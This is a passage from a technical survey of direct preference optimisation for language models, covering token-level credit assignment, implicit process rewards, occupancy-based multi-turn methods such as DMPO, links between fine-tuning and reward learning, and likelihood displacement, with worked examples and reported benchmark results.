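The first sum is over the preferred sequence, the second is over the other sequence, and γ discounts later steps. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty adds the reference policy to the formula. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case in which both sequences start from the same state and each is a single action, which here is a whole response.

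For complete responses to one prompt, the two accounts of human judgement make identical predictions, because the sum of the advantages is the total reward minus V(x). Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this equivalence for text in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*. For unfinished text, the predictions can differ. In the two-token example, with the reward at the end, a first "a" and a first "b" both have a summed reward of zero, so the summed-reward account predicts that people will be indifferent between them. The regret model predicts that they will prefer "a" 71% of the time.

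*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted real people's choices between segments better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) then examined the case where people judge by regret but the developer fits summed rewards. The fitted "reward" is then the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues show that this error is harmless when the fit is exact, because the advantage, used as a reward, has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

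Hejna and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With finite data, they use linear algebra to reach the same conclusion as the two-token example. Each comparison is a row of a matrix that multiplies the vector of all log-probabilities. If the matrix maps a change in the log-probabilities to zero, and the result is still a valid policy, the loss stays the same. Such changes usually exist when there are far more state-action pairs than comparisons. Some of the policies that minimise the loss put high probability on actions outside the data. To counter this, they give the rejected sequence a smaller weight, so that the loss is lower for policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

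When comparisons were sparse, their method beat the alternatives on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. The labels for these tasks were computed from regret, so they satisfied the method's main assumption by construction. Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences were mixed. On a dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the method scored 109 and a two-stage baseline scored 89, but on one from a walking robot, the method scored 48 and the baseline scored 72.

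Zeng and colleagues' method shows that a token-level derivation can also produce a loss different from DPO's. They compute Q as if the reference policy, rather than the optimal one, will generate the rest of the response. As a result, the normalising terms for the two responses don't cancel, and a per-token KL term remains in the loss. In the two-token example, this Q undervalues the first "a", so their target policy gives "aa" a probability of 53%, compared with 57% under the RLHF optimum.

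### Early checks on credit and search

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention an offer of "250k" and a "management position", then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The two errors stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The researchers present two more examples of this kind and describe the evidence as qualitative.

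Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a less favourable example, from a set of school mathematics problems, in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. The DPO log-ratios were high on line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution, but not on decisive numbers such as "$7" and "$133". Chen and colleagues instead trained a separate model to score tokens without generating them. Reinforcement learning with its scores gave an average first-attempt accuracy on mathematics 4.56 points higher than with a token-level process reward model.

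Such pictures are hard to interpret because, even when the advantages are correct, the large negative one may not be on the token where a reader notices the error. If an earlier token has already made the wrong number inevitable, the number itself should have an advantage close to zero, like the second token after "b".

The other 2024 check concerned search. If a search algorithm looks for the partial response with the highest total of rewards, reference terms and remaining value, the values again cancel, so the search is equivalent to finding the most likely continuation under the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial responses in parallel. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries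 became much longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimising the learned reward. The gain fits the theory but is weak evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens, because beam search uses only the likelihood of the text and can also help models that were not trained on preferences.

The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) found limited overlap between the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in DPO training and those at the end. Scores fluctuated most where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token (a rank correlation of 0.86). Zhao and colleagues used both signals to weight tokens during training. For one version of Llama-3-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. Unequal weights also break the cancellation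 behind the DPO loss, so the paper describes its objective as an approximation.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because one can check individual steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers normally train it on step labels, which are expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed reading the step scores from log-ratios trained only on whole solutions. They rely on an identity for the start of a response:

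β log(π_θ(prefix)/π_ref(prefix)) = β log E[exp(r_θ(y)/β)].

Here r_θ is the implicit reward of a finished response, and the average is over the reference policy's completions of the prefix. In the two-token example, the completions of "a" have implicit rewards of 0.83 and −0.56, and the formula gives 0.36, the log-ratio of the first "a". A step's score is the formula's value at the end of the step minus its value at the start.

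The identity does not depend on the training loss, so Yuan and colleagues also applied it to models trained on single solutions marked right or wrong. But the identity relates a model's prefix scores only to the same model's scores for complete responses. If the model's scores are wrong for solutions that were not in its training data, its prefix scores will reflect those errors.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Three models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the trained model picked the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The DPO version chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a reimplemented method that used automatically generated step labels. Preparing and training that method took about 39 times as much computation as the implicit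 version that needed the least. Adding step labels to the DPO version changed its average by less than half a percentage point, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels were noisy.

These results show that the scores help to select complete solutions but are less informative about individual steps. A good part of the benefit was available before Yuan and colleagues trained the scorer. Single samples were correct about 39% of the time, and selecting by the log-probabilities of the original model, which Meta had already trained on preferences, reached 45.8%. Although the DPO-trained model was good at scoring solutions, it became worse at solving problems itself, with accuracy falling from 45.2% before training to 25.8% after.

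### Training every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mismatch between training, which constrains the sum of a response's log-ratios, and step scoring, which uses the parts of that sum. Many ways of dividing the sum fit the labels equally well, so the parts can reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues than explicit ones do.

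Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it on every prefix. Their method, prefix-value learning, fits the average log-ratio of the tokens so far to whether the finished solution was correct. Every prefix of a correct solution gets a positive label, even if some steps were wrong. Over many sampled solutions, the labels estimate how often the policy succeeds from a given point. Each token's credit is the change in the prefix's summed log-ratio when that token is added.

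They compared this with DPO and with Yuan and colleagues' implicit process rewards, trained on correct and incorrect solutions. The first three columns give F1 scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the incorrect step in a solution. The last three give the average accuracy when each model selects among complete solutions.

| Model | Finding errors: DPO | Implicit process rewards | Prefix values | Selecting solutions: DPO | Implicit process rewards | Prefix values |
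|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The methods select solutions about equally well, but prefix-value learning finds errors better on all four models. We would expect this if whole-solution labels determine the total credit for a solution but not how it is divided among tokens. The lead over DPO shrinks from 11.3 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.2 on the 8-billion-parameter one, so larger models may divide the credit more sensibly without extra supervision. However, the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of how credit is divided, because the ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training data and prefix-value learning also adds length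 normalisation and a margin to the loss.

Prefix-value learning cannot make a log-ratio represent every set of success rates either. If every possible first token led to a correct answer 90% of the time, each would need a positive log-ratio, but the tokens' probabilities sum to one, so they cannot all rise. In the version they update during reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues remove this particular conflict by adding the prompt's average success rate as a baseline.

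They also tested whether the credits help to train a policy. When GRPO used only a final-answer check, the four models, in the order of the table, averaged 14.5%, 33.5%, 4.2% and 9.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding token credits from DPO changed these averages to 14.0%, 34.3%, 4.5% and 8.8%, a gain for two models and a loss for the other two. Credits from prefix-value learning gave 16.3%, 36.3%, 4.7% and 9.9%.

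## State visitation and occupancy

A policy can give the right next token a high probability after a certain prefix and still almost never produce that prefix. Token log-ratios describe the policy's choice at each prefix but not how often the policy reaches it. The occupancy measure from reinforcement learning captures both, and researchers have used it to extend DPO to multi-turn tasks and to relate DPO to ordinary fine-tuning.

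### Reaching a prefix and acting well there

The state occupancy d^π(s) is the share of its steps that a policy π spends in state s. The state-action occupancy d^π(s, a) is the share of steps on which it is in s and chooses a, so

d^π(s, a) = d^π(s) π(a|s).

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines state visitation and occupancy for language models by sampling responses and weighting each position, with the weights in each response summing to one. The weights can be equal or shrink at each step by a discount factor γ. The two factors on the right separate reaching a useful prefix from choosing well once there.

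In the two-token example, with equal weights, the prefix "a" has an occupancy of 0.25 under the reference policy and 0.36 under the RLHF optimum. The probability of a second "a" after that prefix rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Together, these changes make "a" followed by "a" about 2.3 times as common, because the optimum reaches the prefix 1.43 times as often and then chooses "a" 1.6 times as often.

DPO computes its loss on the prefixes of recorded responses, which stay the same throughout training. The RLHF objective averages over responses from the current policy, so its prefixes change as the policy does. If the recorded responses came from the reference policy, the two sets of prefixes match at first and become less similar during training.

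The difference disappears if the comparisons determine the whole policy. With real data, the DPO loss does not constrain behaviour after prefixes that only the trained policy produces, and small errors can accumulate after those prefixes. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the kind of text it trained on, only 37% of its responses still resemble that text after 100 steps.

Zhao and colleagues define a policy's effective support as the state-action pairs whose occupancy exceeds some threshold. They say offline preference optimisation usually redistributes probability within this support, while other methods, such as fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, can add to it. The definition is hard to apply literally to long text. If every token had a probability of one half, a particular 100-token prefix would appear about once in 10^30 responses, so a usable threshold would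 require grouping similar prefixes.

### When the environment responds

Occupancy matters more when a model acts as an agent and its actions alternate with responses from a user, a website or a program. Here the policy controls only the actions, each of which is a whole message or command. The state contains the task and everything that has happened so far.

With RLHF's usual penalty on the policy, the optimal log-ratios satisfy

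β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The only change from the token-level formula is the expectation, which averages over the environment's possible responses. Adding these terms along a trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) gives

Σ_t β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_0) − Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

The last sum measures how much better the environment's responses turned out than expected. In a deterministic environment, this sum is zero, and DPO applies unchanged to the agent's actions.

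In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rely on this result for agents that fix software. They treat code execution as deterministic and prefer trajectories whose final code passes the tests. They also add an entropy bonus with weight λ, which makes the optimal policy proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r/(β+λ)). If the reference policy produces one correct solution four times as often as another, DPO's optimum keeps that 4:1 ratio, while setting λ equal to β reduces it to 2:1. The bonus thus preserves variety among correct solutions, which helps when developers sample many attempts and select the best.

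When the environment is random, DPO can learn to favour an action with a lower average reward. Suppose an agent can call one of two tools. The first always returns a result worth 2, and the second returns one worth 10 in 30% of calls and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. RLHF with these rewards favours the second tool. But if labelers compare one result from each tool and follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the second only 38% of the time. DPO's loss includes only the choice of tool, not the result, so training makes the second tool less likely. A reward model that takes the results as input could avoid this error by learning the value of each result.

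### A penalty on occupancy

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take a different route. They argue that with a penalty on the policy, the partition function depends on the current state and so cannot cancel over several turns. This is too strong, because in a deterministic environment the intermediate values do cancel. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in occupancy instead, maximising

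E[r(s, a)] − β KL(d^π ‖ d^ref),

where the average is over state-action pairs from d^π, and d^ref is the reference policy's occupancy. If d^π could be any distribution, the same algebra as in the original DPO derivation would give

d*(s, a) = d^ref(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Here Z sums over all state-action pairs, so it is a single constant. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(d*(s, a)/d^ref(s, a)) + β log Z.

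Shi and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to discounted rewards, Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t). In a trajectory with T turns, β log Z has a total weight of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) in this sum, so it cancels between two trajectories only if they have the same number of turns. The researchers therefore divide each sum by this weight. This makes each trajectory's score a weighted average of its rewards, and β log Z cancels even when the trajectories differ in length.

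The remaining step replaces occupancies with policy probabilities. Because a state contains the full history, only one sequence of actions and responses leads to it. The discount and the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

log(d^π(s_t, a_t)/d^ref(s_t, a_t)) = Σ_{k≤t} log(π(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k)).

The first action contributes to this ratio at every step, while the last contributes only once. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss,

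−log σ(Σ₊ β φ(t, T_w) log(π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) − Σ₋ β φ(t, T_l) log(π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))),

where the first sum is over the preferred trajectory, the second is over the other one, T_w and T_l are their lengths, and

φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

For a trajectory of three turns, the weights are:

| Discount factor γ | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
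| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Near 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

As γ approaches zero, DMPO becomes DPO on the first action alone. No value of γ gives the equal weights that DPO uses for a whole response.

Dividing by length also changes the assumption about what people prefer. Suppose two shopping agents each earn a reward of 1 for a correct purchase, one after three turns and the other after ten. With γ near 1, their total rewards are equal but their averages per turn are 0.33 and 0.10, so the normalised model predicts that people prefer the quicker agent 56% of the time. This may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about labelers that does not follow from the objective.

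Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, call the normalisation a heuristic and argue that DMPO wrongly counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy and again in the preference model. The first criticism is sound, but the second is weaker because the discount in the occupancy cancels from the ratio. That leaves a choice about whether preferences depend on discounted or undiscounted rewards.

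### Flow conservation

A more basic problem is that Shi and colleagues' closed form for d* omits the flow constraint that every occupancy measure must satisfy. A policy can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, so the total occupancy of all actions in a state must equal the flow into that state from earlier state-action pairs (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017, *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*).

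Suppose an agent first chooses A or B, and each choice leads to only one possible second step. The reference policy chooses A and B equally often, so with equal weights on the two steps, all four state-action pairs have an occupancy of 1/4. The step after A has a reward of β ln 3, and the other three state-action pairs have a reward of zero.

| State-action pair | Reference occupancy | DMPO's closed form | Best achievable occupancy |
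|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Choose B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Step after A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Step after B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The formula triples the occupancy of the rewarded step and rescales, which gives that step an occupancy of 1/2 and the choice of A an occupancy of 1/6. No policy can produce both values, because the agent takes the step after A exactly as often as it chooses A. The best occupancy a policy can produce comes from choosing A with a probability of about 0.63.

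Neu and colleagues derive the correct solution, whose exponent contains the advantage, r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s), rather than only the reward, as in DMPO's formula. The values V enforce the flow constraint by crediting earlier actions for the rewards they make reachable.

The final loss can still be correct despite these missing values. In a deterministic environment, they cancel as before, leaving only the value of the shared starting state. If the trajectories also have equal lengths and preferences follow DMPO's normalised model, its loss has the correct minimum even though the derivation uses an impossible distribution. In the example, minimising the loss gives A a probability of exactly 0.63. If the lengths differ, the normalisation divides the starting value by different amounts, so it no longer cancels. Random responses from the environment add the same luck term as before.

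Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the closed form may be unattainable because each new state must contain the previous state and action. They describe DMPO as a good approximation that is exact "in many cases", but do not say which.

Even when DMPO solves its own objective, the solution differs from RLHF's. In the example, a penalty on the policy would give A a probability of 0.75. The occupancy penalty is stricter because it charges for the first choice again at the second step. More generally, for trajectories of length T whose states contain the full history,

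KL(d^π ‖ d^ref) = E[Σ_t φ(t, T) log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))].

The occupancy penalty is therefore a policy penalty that gives more weight to early actions. This weakens one of Shi and colleagues' reasons for using it, that matching occupancies teaches an agent to return to an expert's path after a mistake. Such a return is possible in robotics, where different histories can lead to the same position. A language agent's mistake stays in its history, so no later action can bring it back to a recorded state. The agent can still recover in practice if the network treats similar histories alike, but the penalty itself does not produce this recovery.

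### Tests of DMPO

In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with DPO on three simulated tasks: shopping on a website (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores described in text (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories served as the preferred ones. The rejected ones came from a fine-tuned model and often contained repeated actions or meaningless words. Average rewards over three random seeds were:

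| Task | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025. DPO scored higher on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models, and its lead with Llama was the largest gap in the table.

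Shi and colleagues then removed the garbled trajectories and compared DMPO with exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which collects new trajectories and applies the DPO loss to them. DMPO and ETO scored nearly the same on WebShop (0.701 and 0.698), but DMPO led more clearly on familiar ScienceWorld tasks (0.724 to 0.685).

On WebShop, a small γ worked best with the garbled data and a larger one with the cleaned data. DPO's performance also fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's did not. Both findings suggest that DMPO helps mainly by giving less weight to the late turns of bad trajectories. Any loss with declining weights could do the same, so the results offer little support for the occupancy argument in particular.

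Ma and colleagues later found no advantage for DMPO over ETO when they trained Llama-3.1-8B for SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations. They scored agents on how well they achieved their goals and maintained relationships. ETO averaged 5.45 and DMPO 5.43 after training on the same data, compared with 5.34 for DPO trained on single turns. With Mistral, DMPO and ETO were again within 0.04 of each other on every score.

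### Comparing actions from a shared state

Ma and colleagues' method averaged 5.63. It uses GPT-4o to find the turn where a failed conversation went wrong, samples five new continuations from just before that turn, and keeps the best one if it improves on the original. GPT-4o then selects the part of the new conversation that made the difference, and the method pairs it with an equally long segment of the failed one. This avoids penalising turns that contained no error and reduces the influence of luck, since a conversation sampled from the beginning may score higher only because the other speaker behaved differently.

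Ma and colleagues present their loss as rigorous because equal lengths cancel Z, but they start from the same closed form as DMPO, so their derivation has the same flow problem. Substituting the occupancy ratio into their preference model would also give the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas the published loss weights them equally. Their loss is ordinary DPO applied to a segment. The derivation with a policy penalty supports it better, although the value of the state at the end of each segment remains in the formula. The labels must therefore reflect both a segment's immediate quality and its effect on the rest of the conversation.

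*DynSess* (2026) applies a similar loss to role-playing agents. A judge compares multi-turn segments that continue the same conversation history, and the loss counts only the agent's tokens, not the simulated user's.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, shorten the comparison to a single action. At each state in an expert trajectory, they sample four actions from the model in training and discard any that match the expert's. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected one. At the optimum, the gap between the two actions' implicit rewards is

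Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻),

where a⁺ is the expert's action and a⁻ the rejected one. V(s) cancels immediately because both actions start from the same state, and Q already averages over the environment's responses. The method therefore needs neither a deterministic environment nor equal lengths. It does assume that the expert's action is better than any different one, which can be wrong when a task has several good solutions.

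Chen and Yuille report the following success rates, in percent, for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The benchmarks test tool calls, customer service for a shop, and web navigation. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on the expert trajectories. The augmented version also rewrites the trajectories in several formats, as Agentic-DPO does.

| Method | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
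| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with augmentation | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Augmentation explains most of the gain over SFT on StableToolBench but little of the gain on τ-bench. On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO matched GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. Each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. ETO's τ-bench results had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between seeds. This wide variation is consistent with the concern about assigning credit across whole trajectories.

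The DPO term depends heavily on fine-tuning both before and during preference training. For a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, removing the SFT term from the loss during preference training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5%, and omitting the initial fine-tuning lowered it to zero. The method also improves only the action part of occupancy, because the rejected actions come from the current model but the states still come from the expert. The model therefore gets no direct training on states that only its own mistakes produce, which Chen and Yuille identify as the main difference from online reinforcement learning.

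### Fine-tuning as implicit reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, use occupancies to argue that SFT learns an implicit reward just as DPO does. They start from an imitation problem, in which the policy's state-action occupancy μ_π should be close to the expert's, μ_E:

min_π D_f(μ_π ‖ μ_E) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Each f-divergence equals the maximum of a certain expression over a set of functions. Calling this function −r and exchanging the order of optimisation turns the problem into

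−min_r {E_expert[f*(−r)] + max_π (E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref))},

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, a function that f determines. The inner maximisation is the RLHF problem for the reward r, and its optimal value is V(s_0). Each reward corresponds to an optimal policy through the log-ratio formula, so a search over rewards is also a search over policies.

Wang and colleagues then choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and set f*(t) = t. The objective becomes the maximum of

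E_expert[r] − V(s_0) = E_expert[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The reference term does not depend on the policy, so this is the usual SFT objective of making the expert's responses as likely as possible.

Wang and colleagues use f*(t) = t for total variation but place no limit on the reward. This formula holds only on a bounded interval, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) notes, and with this definition of total variation the interval runs from −½ to ½. *f-GAN* (2016), which developed this way of using f-divergences to train generative models, stresses that the function has to stay within these limits.

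For example, suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the expert produces the first 90% of the time, and β = 1. SFT on unlimited data gives the first response a probability of 0.90, while minimising total variation plus the KL penalty gives it 0.73. The second figure is lower because the bound limits the difference between the two implicit rewards to 1, and matching the expert requires a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. The two methods give the same result only if β is below about 0.46.

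If f*(t) = t without any bound, the matching divergence is zero when the two occupancies are identical and infinite otherwise. SFT therefore follows from requiring an exact match with the expert. The reference policy drops out because a penalty on other policies has no effect when only one policy is allowed.

Wang and colleagues also assume that training starts from a reward for which the initial policy is already optimal. This assumption is harmless, since a constant reward makes the reference policy optimal. But, as with the Q-function reading, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Any training method therefore moves through pairs of rewards and optimal policies, so the fact that SFT and DPO both do this is little evidence of whether they move in the same direction.

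Their experiments suggest that the directions can conflict. They split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated rounds of SFT and DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 12.9% after the third round of DPO, fell to 8.4% after the next round of SFT, and did not recover in the final round of DPO. Combining the two losses also gave poor results.

Wang and colleagues' more practical proposal, a lower learning rate during SFT, worked better. The reference policy has no effect on SFT's gradient, so they recommend the lower rate to keep the model near its starting point. After DPO, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B. However, with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, Mistral-7B's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The gains do not confirm the theory, because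 a lower learning rate may also help by reducing overfitting to the demonstrations.

### Imitating the chosen responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, make a related claim: RLHF, and DPO with it, imitates the distribution of chosen responses. They define a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) and fit it to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood. For each chosen response, the loss is

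−r(x, y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)).

Replacing the reference policy with a distribution that puts half its probability on y_w and half on y_l makes the sum tractable. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes the usual reward-model loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). In this analysis, the reinforcement learning stage turns the fitted distribution into a policy that can generate text directly.

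The argument depends mostly on this replacement, which substitutes the two responses in each pair for the model's whole range of responses. The substitution hides the difference between imitating the chosen responses and optimizing the RLHF objective, as the example with responses A, B and C shows. If labelers compare independent samples from the reference policy, the chosen responses are A 35% of the time, B 34% and C 30%. A is the most common even though it is the worst, because the reference policy produces it often. Imitation would reproduce these percentages, while the RLHF optimum with β = 1 gives 18%, 29% and 53%.

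DPO reweights the reference policy by the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one, raised to the power 1/β. If the chosen responses come from an expert, the rejected ones come independently from the reference policy, and β = 1, the optimum is therefore exactly the expert's distribution. With a smaller β, DPO exaggerates the expert's differences from the reference policy.

Chen and Yuille prove that when the rejected actions are sampled from the reference policy, the first DPO update points in the same direction as SFT on the expert's actions and is β/2 times as large. Their method uses the most probable wrong action as the rejected one, so it meets this condition only approximately.

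Xiao and colleagues also ask why SFT on chosen responses does worse than RLHF if both imitate the same distribution. They attribute the difference to the two methods using opposite directions of the KL divergence, so that SFT spreads probability over everything in the data while RLHF concentrates on the most rewarded responses. But in the example with A, B and C, the two methods have different targets, so they would disagree even with a tabular policy and unlimited data, when the direction of the divergence makes no difference.

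Direct imitation learning (DIL) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It fits the log-ratio log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) with separate terms for chosen and rejected responses, so unlike DPO it constrains the probability of each response as well as the gap between them. In the version with a logistic loss, the ideal probability of each response is its reference probability times the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected. This equals the chosen distribution only if the rejected responses follow the reference policy. For responses A, B and C, the required probabilities are 0.27, 0.40 and 0.63, which add up to 1.30, so no policy can satisfy all three.

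## How training moves the probabilities of responses

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses' implicit rewards, so training can lower it by making the chosen response more likely or the rejected one less likely. Often both become less likely, but the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss decreases.

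### The gradient of the loss

For one labelled pair, the derivative of the loss, −log σ(u), with respect to the implicit reward gap u is −σ(−u). The reference policy is frozen, so only the trained policy contributes to the gradient of u, and the chain rule gives

∇loss = −β σ(−u) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves the parameters opposite to the gradient, so each step combines ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response with the reverse of fine-tuning on the rejected one. Both parts have the same weight, σ(−u), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as training separates the two responses.

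Suppose a prompt has three responses, each with an independent logit. The chosen response has probability 0.2, the rejected one 0.5, and a third, which nobody compared, 0.3. A small step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the third's unchanged. After renormalisation, the three probabilities change in proportion to +0.26, −0.35 and +0.09. The third response gains because the rejected response was more likely than the chosen one. If those two probabilities were swapped, the third response's probability would fall, in proportion to −0.09.

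The chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x), which is never negative. Larger steps on this pair also raise it, because they lower the odds of both other responses relative to the chosen one. So when training a real model on a single pair lowers the chosen response's probability, the cause must be parameters that affect several responses at once. With such parameters, even a small gradient step can lower that probability, and a large step can lower it where a first-order approximation predicts a rise.

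### When responses share parameters

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l,

rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem about one training step. The probability of the chosen response falls when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which requires the rejected response's gradient, g_l, to be longer than the chosen response's gradient, g_w, and to point in a similar direction. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one by 3, so the gap still widens by 2.

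A training step can raise the probability of the rejected response if the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, g_w, is longer than the rejected response's, g_l. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling between the two probabilities gradient entanglement and warns that it could make unsafe rejected responses more likely. A small step can't lower the chosen response's probability while raising the rejected one's, because it increases the chosen log-probability relative to the rejected one in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖².

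The length condition also suggests why fine-tuning on chosen responses before DPO can make displacement worse. A token's gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as its probability approaches one. Fine-tuning makes the chosen tokens likely, which tends to shorten g_w, while the gradient of an unlikely rejected response stays long.

Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then declined, and the expression for the chosen response changed from positive to negative, as the theorem predicts. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell throughout. The theorem follows directly from calculus, so the agreement mainly shows that the training steps were small enough for the approximation to work.

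Two of their other claims are too strong. The first is that the chosen response's probability always gains on the rejected one's, even when both fall. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. A chosen response that drops from 0.9 to 0.8 loses 0.1, while a rejected response at 0.01 can lose at most 0.01. The second is that when the chosen response's probability falls, the lost probability goes mainly to the response that was most likely beforehand. But the log-probability of any response z changes in proportion to g_z·(g_w − g_l), so whether it rises depends on its gradient and not just on its starting probability.

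Their test of the second claim used the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers, trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, and left the most likely answer out of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the answer they had left out. The test doesn't show what happens under displacement, because the chosen answers became more likely.

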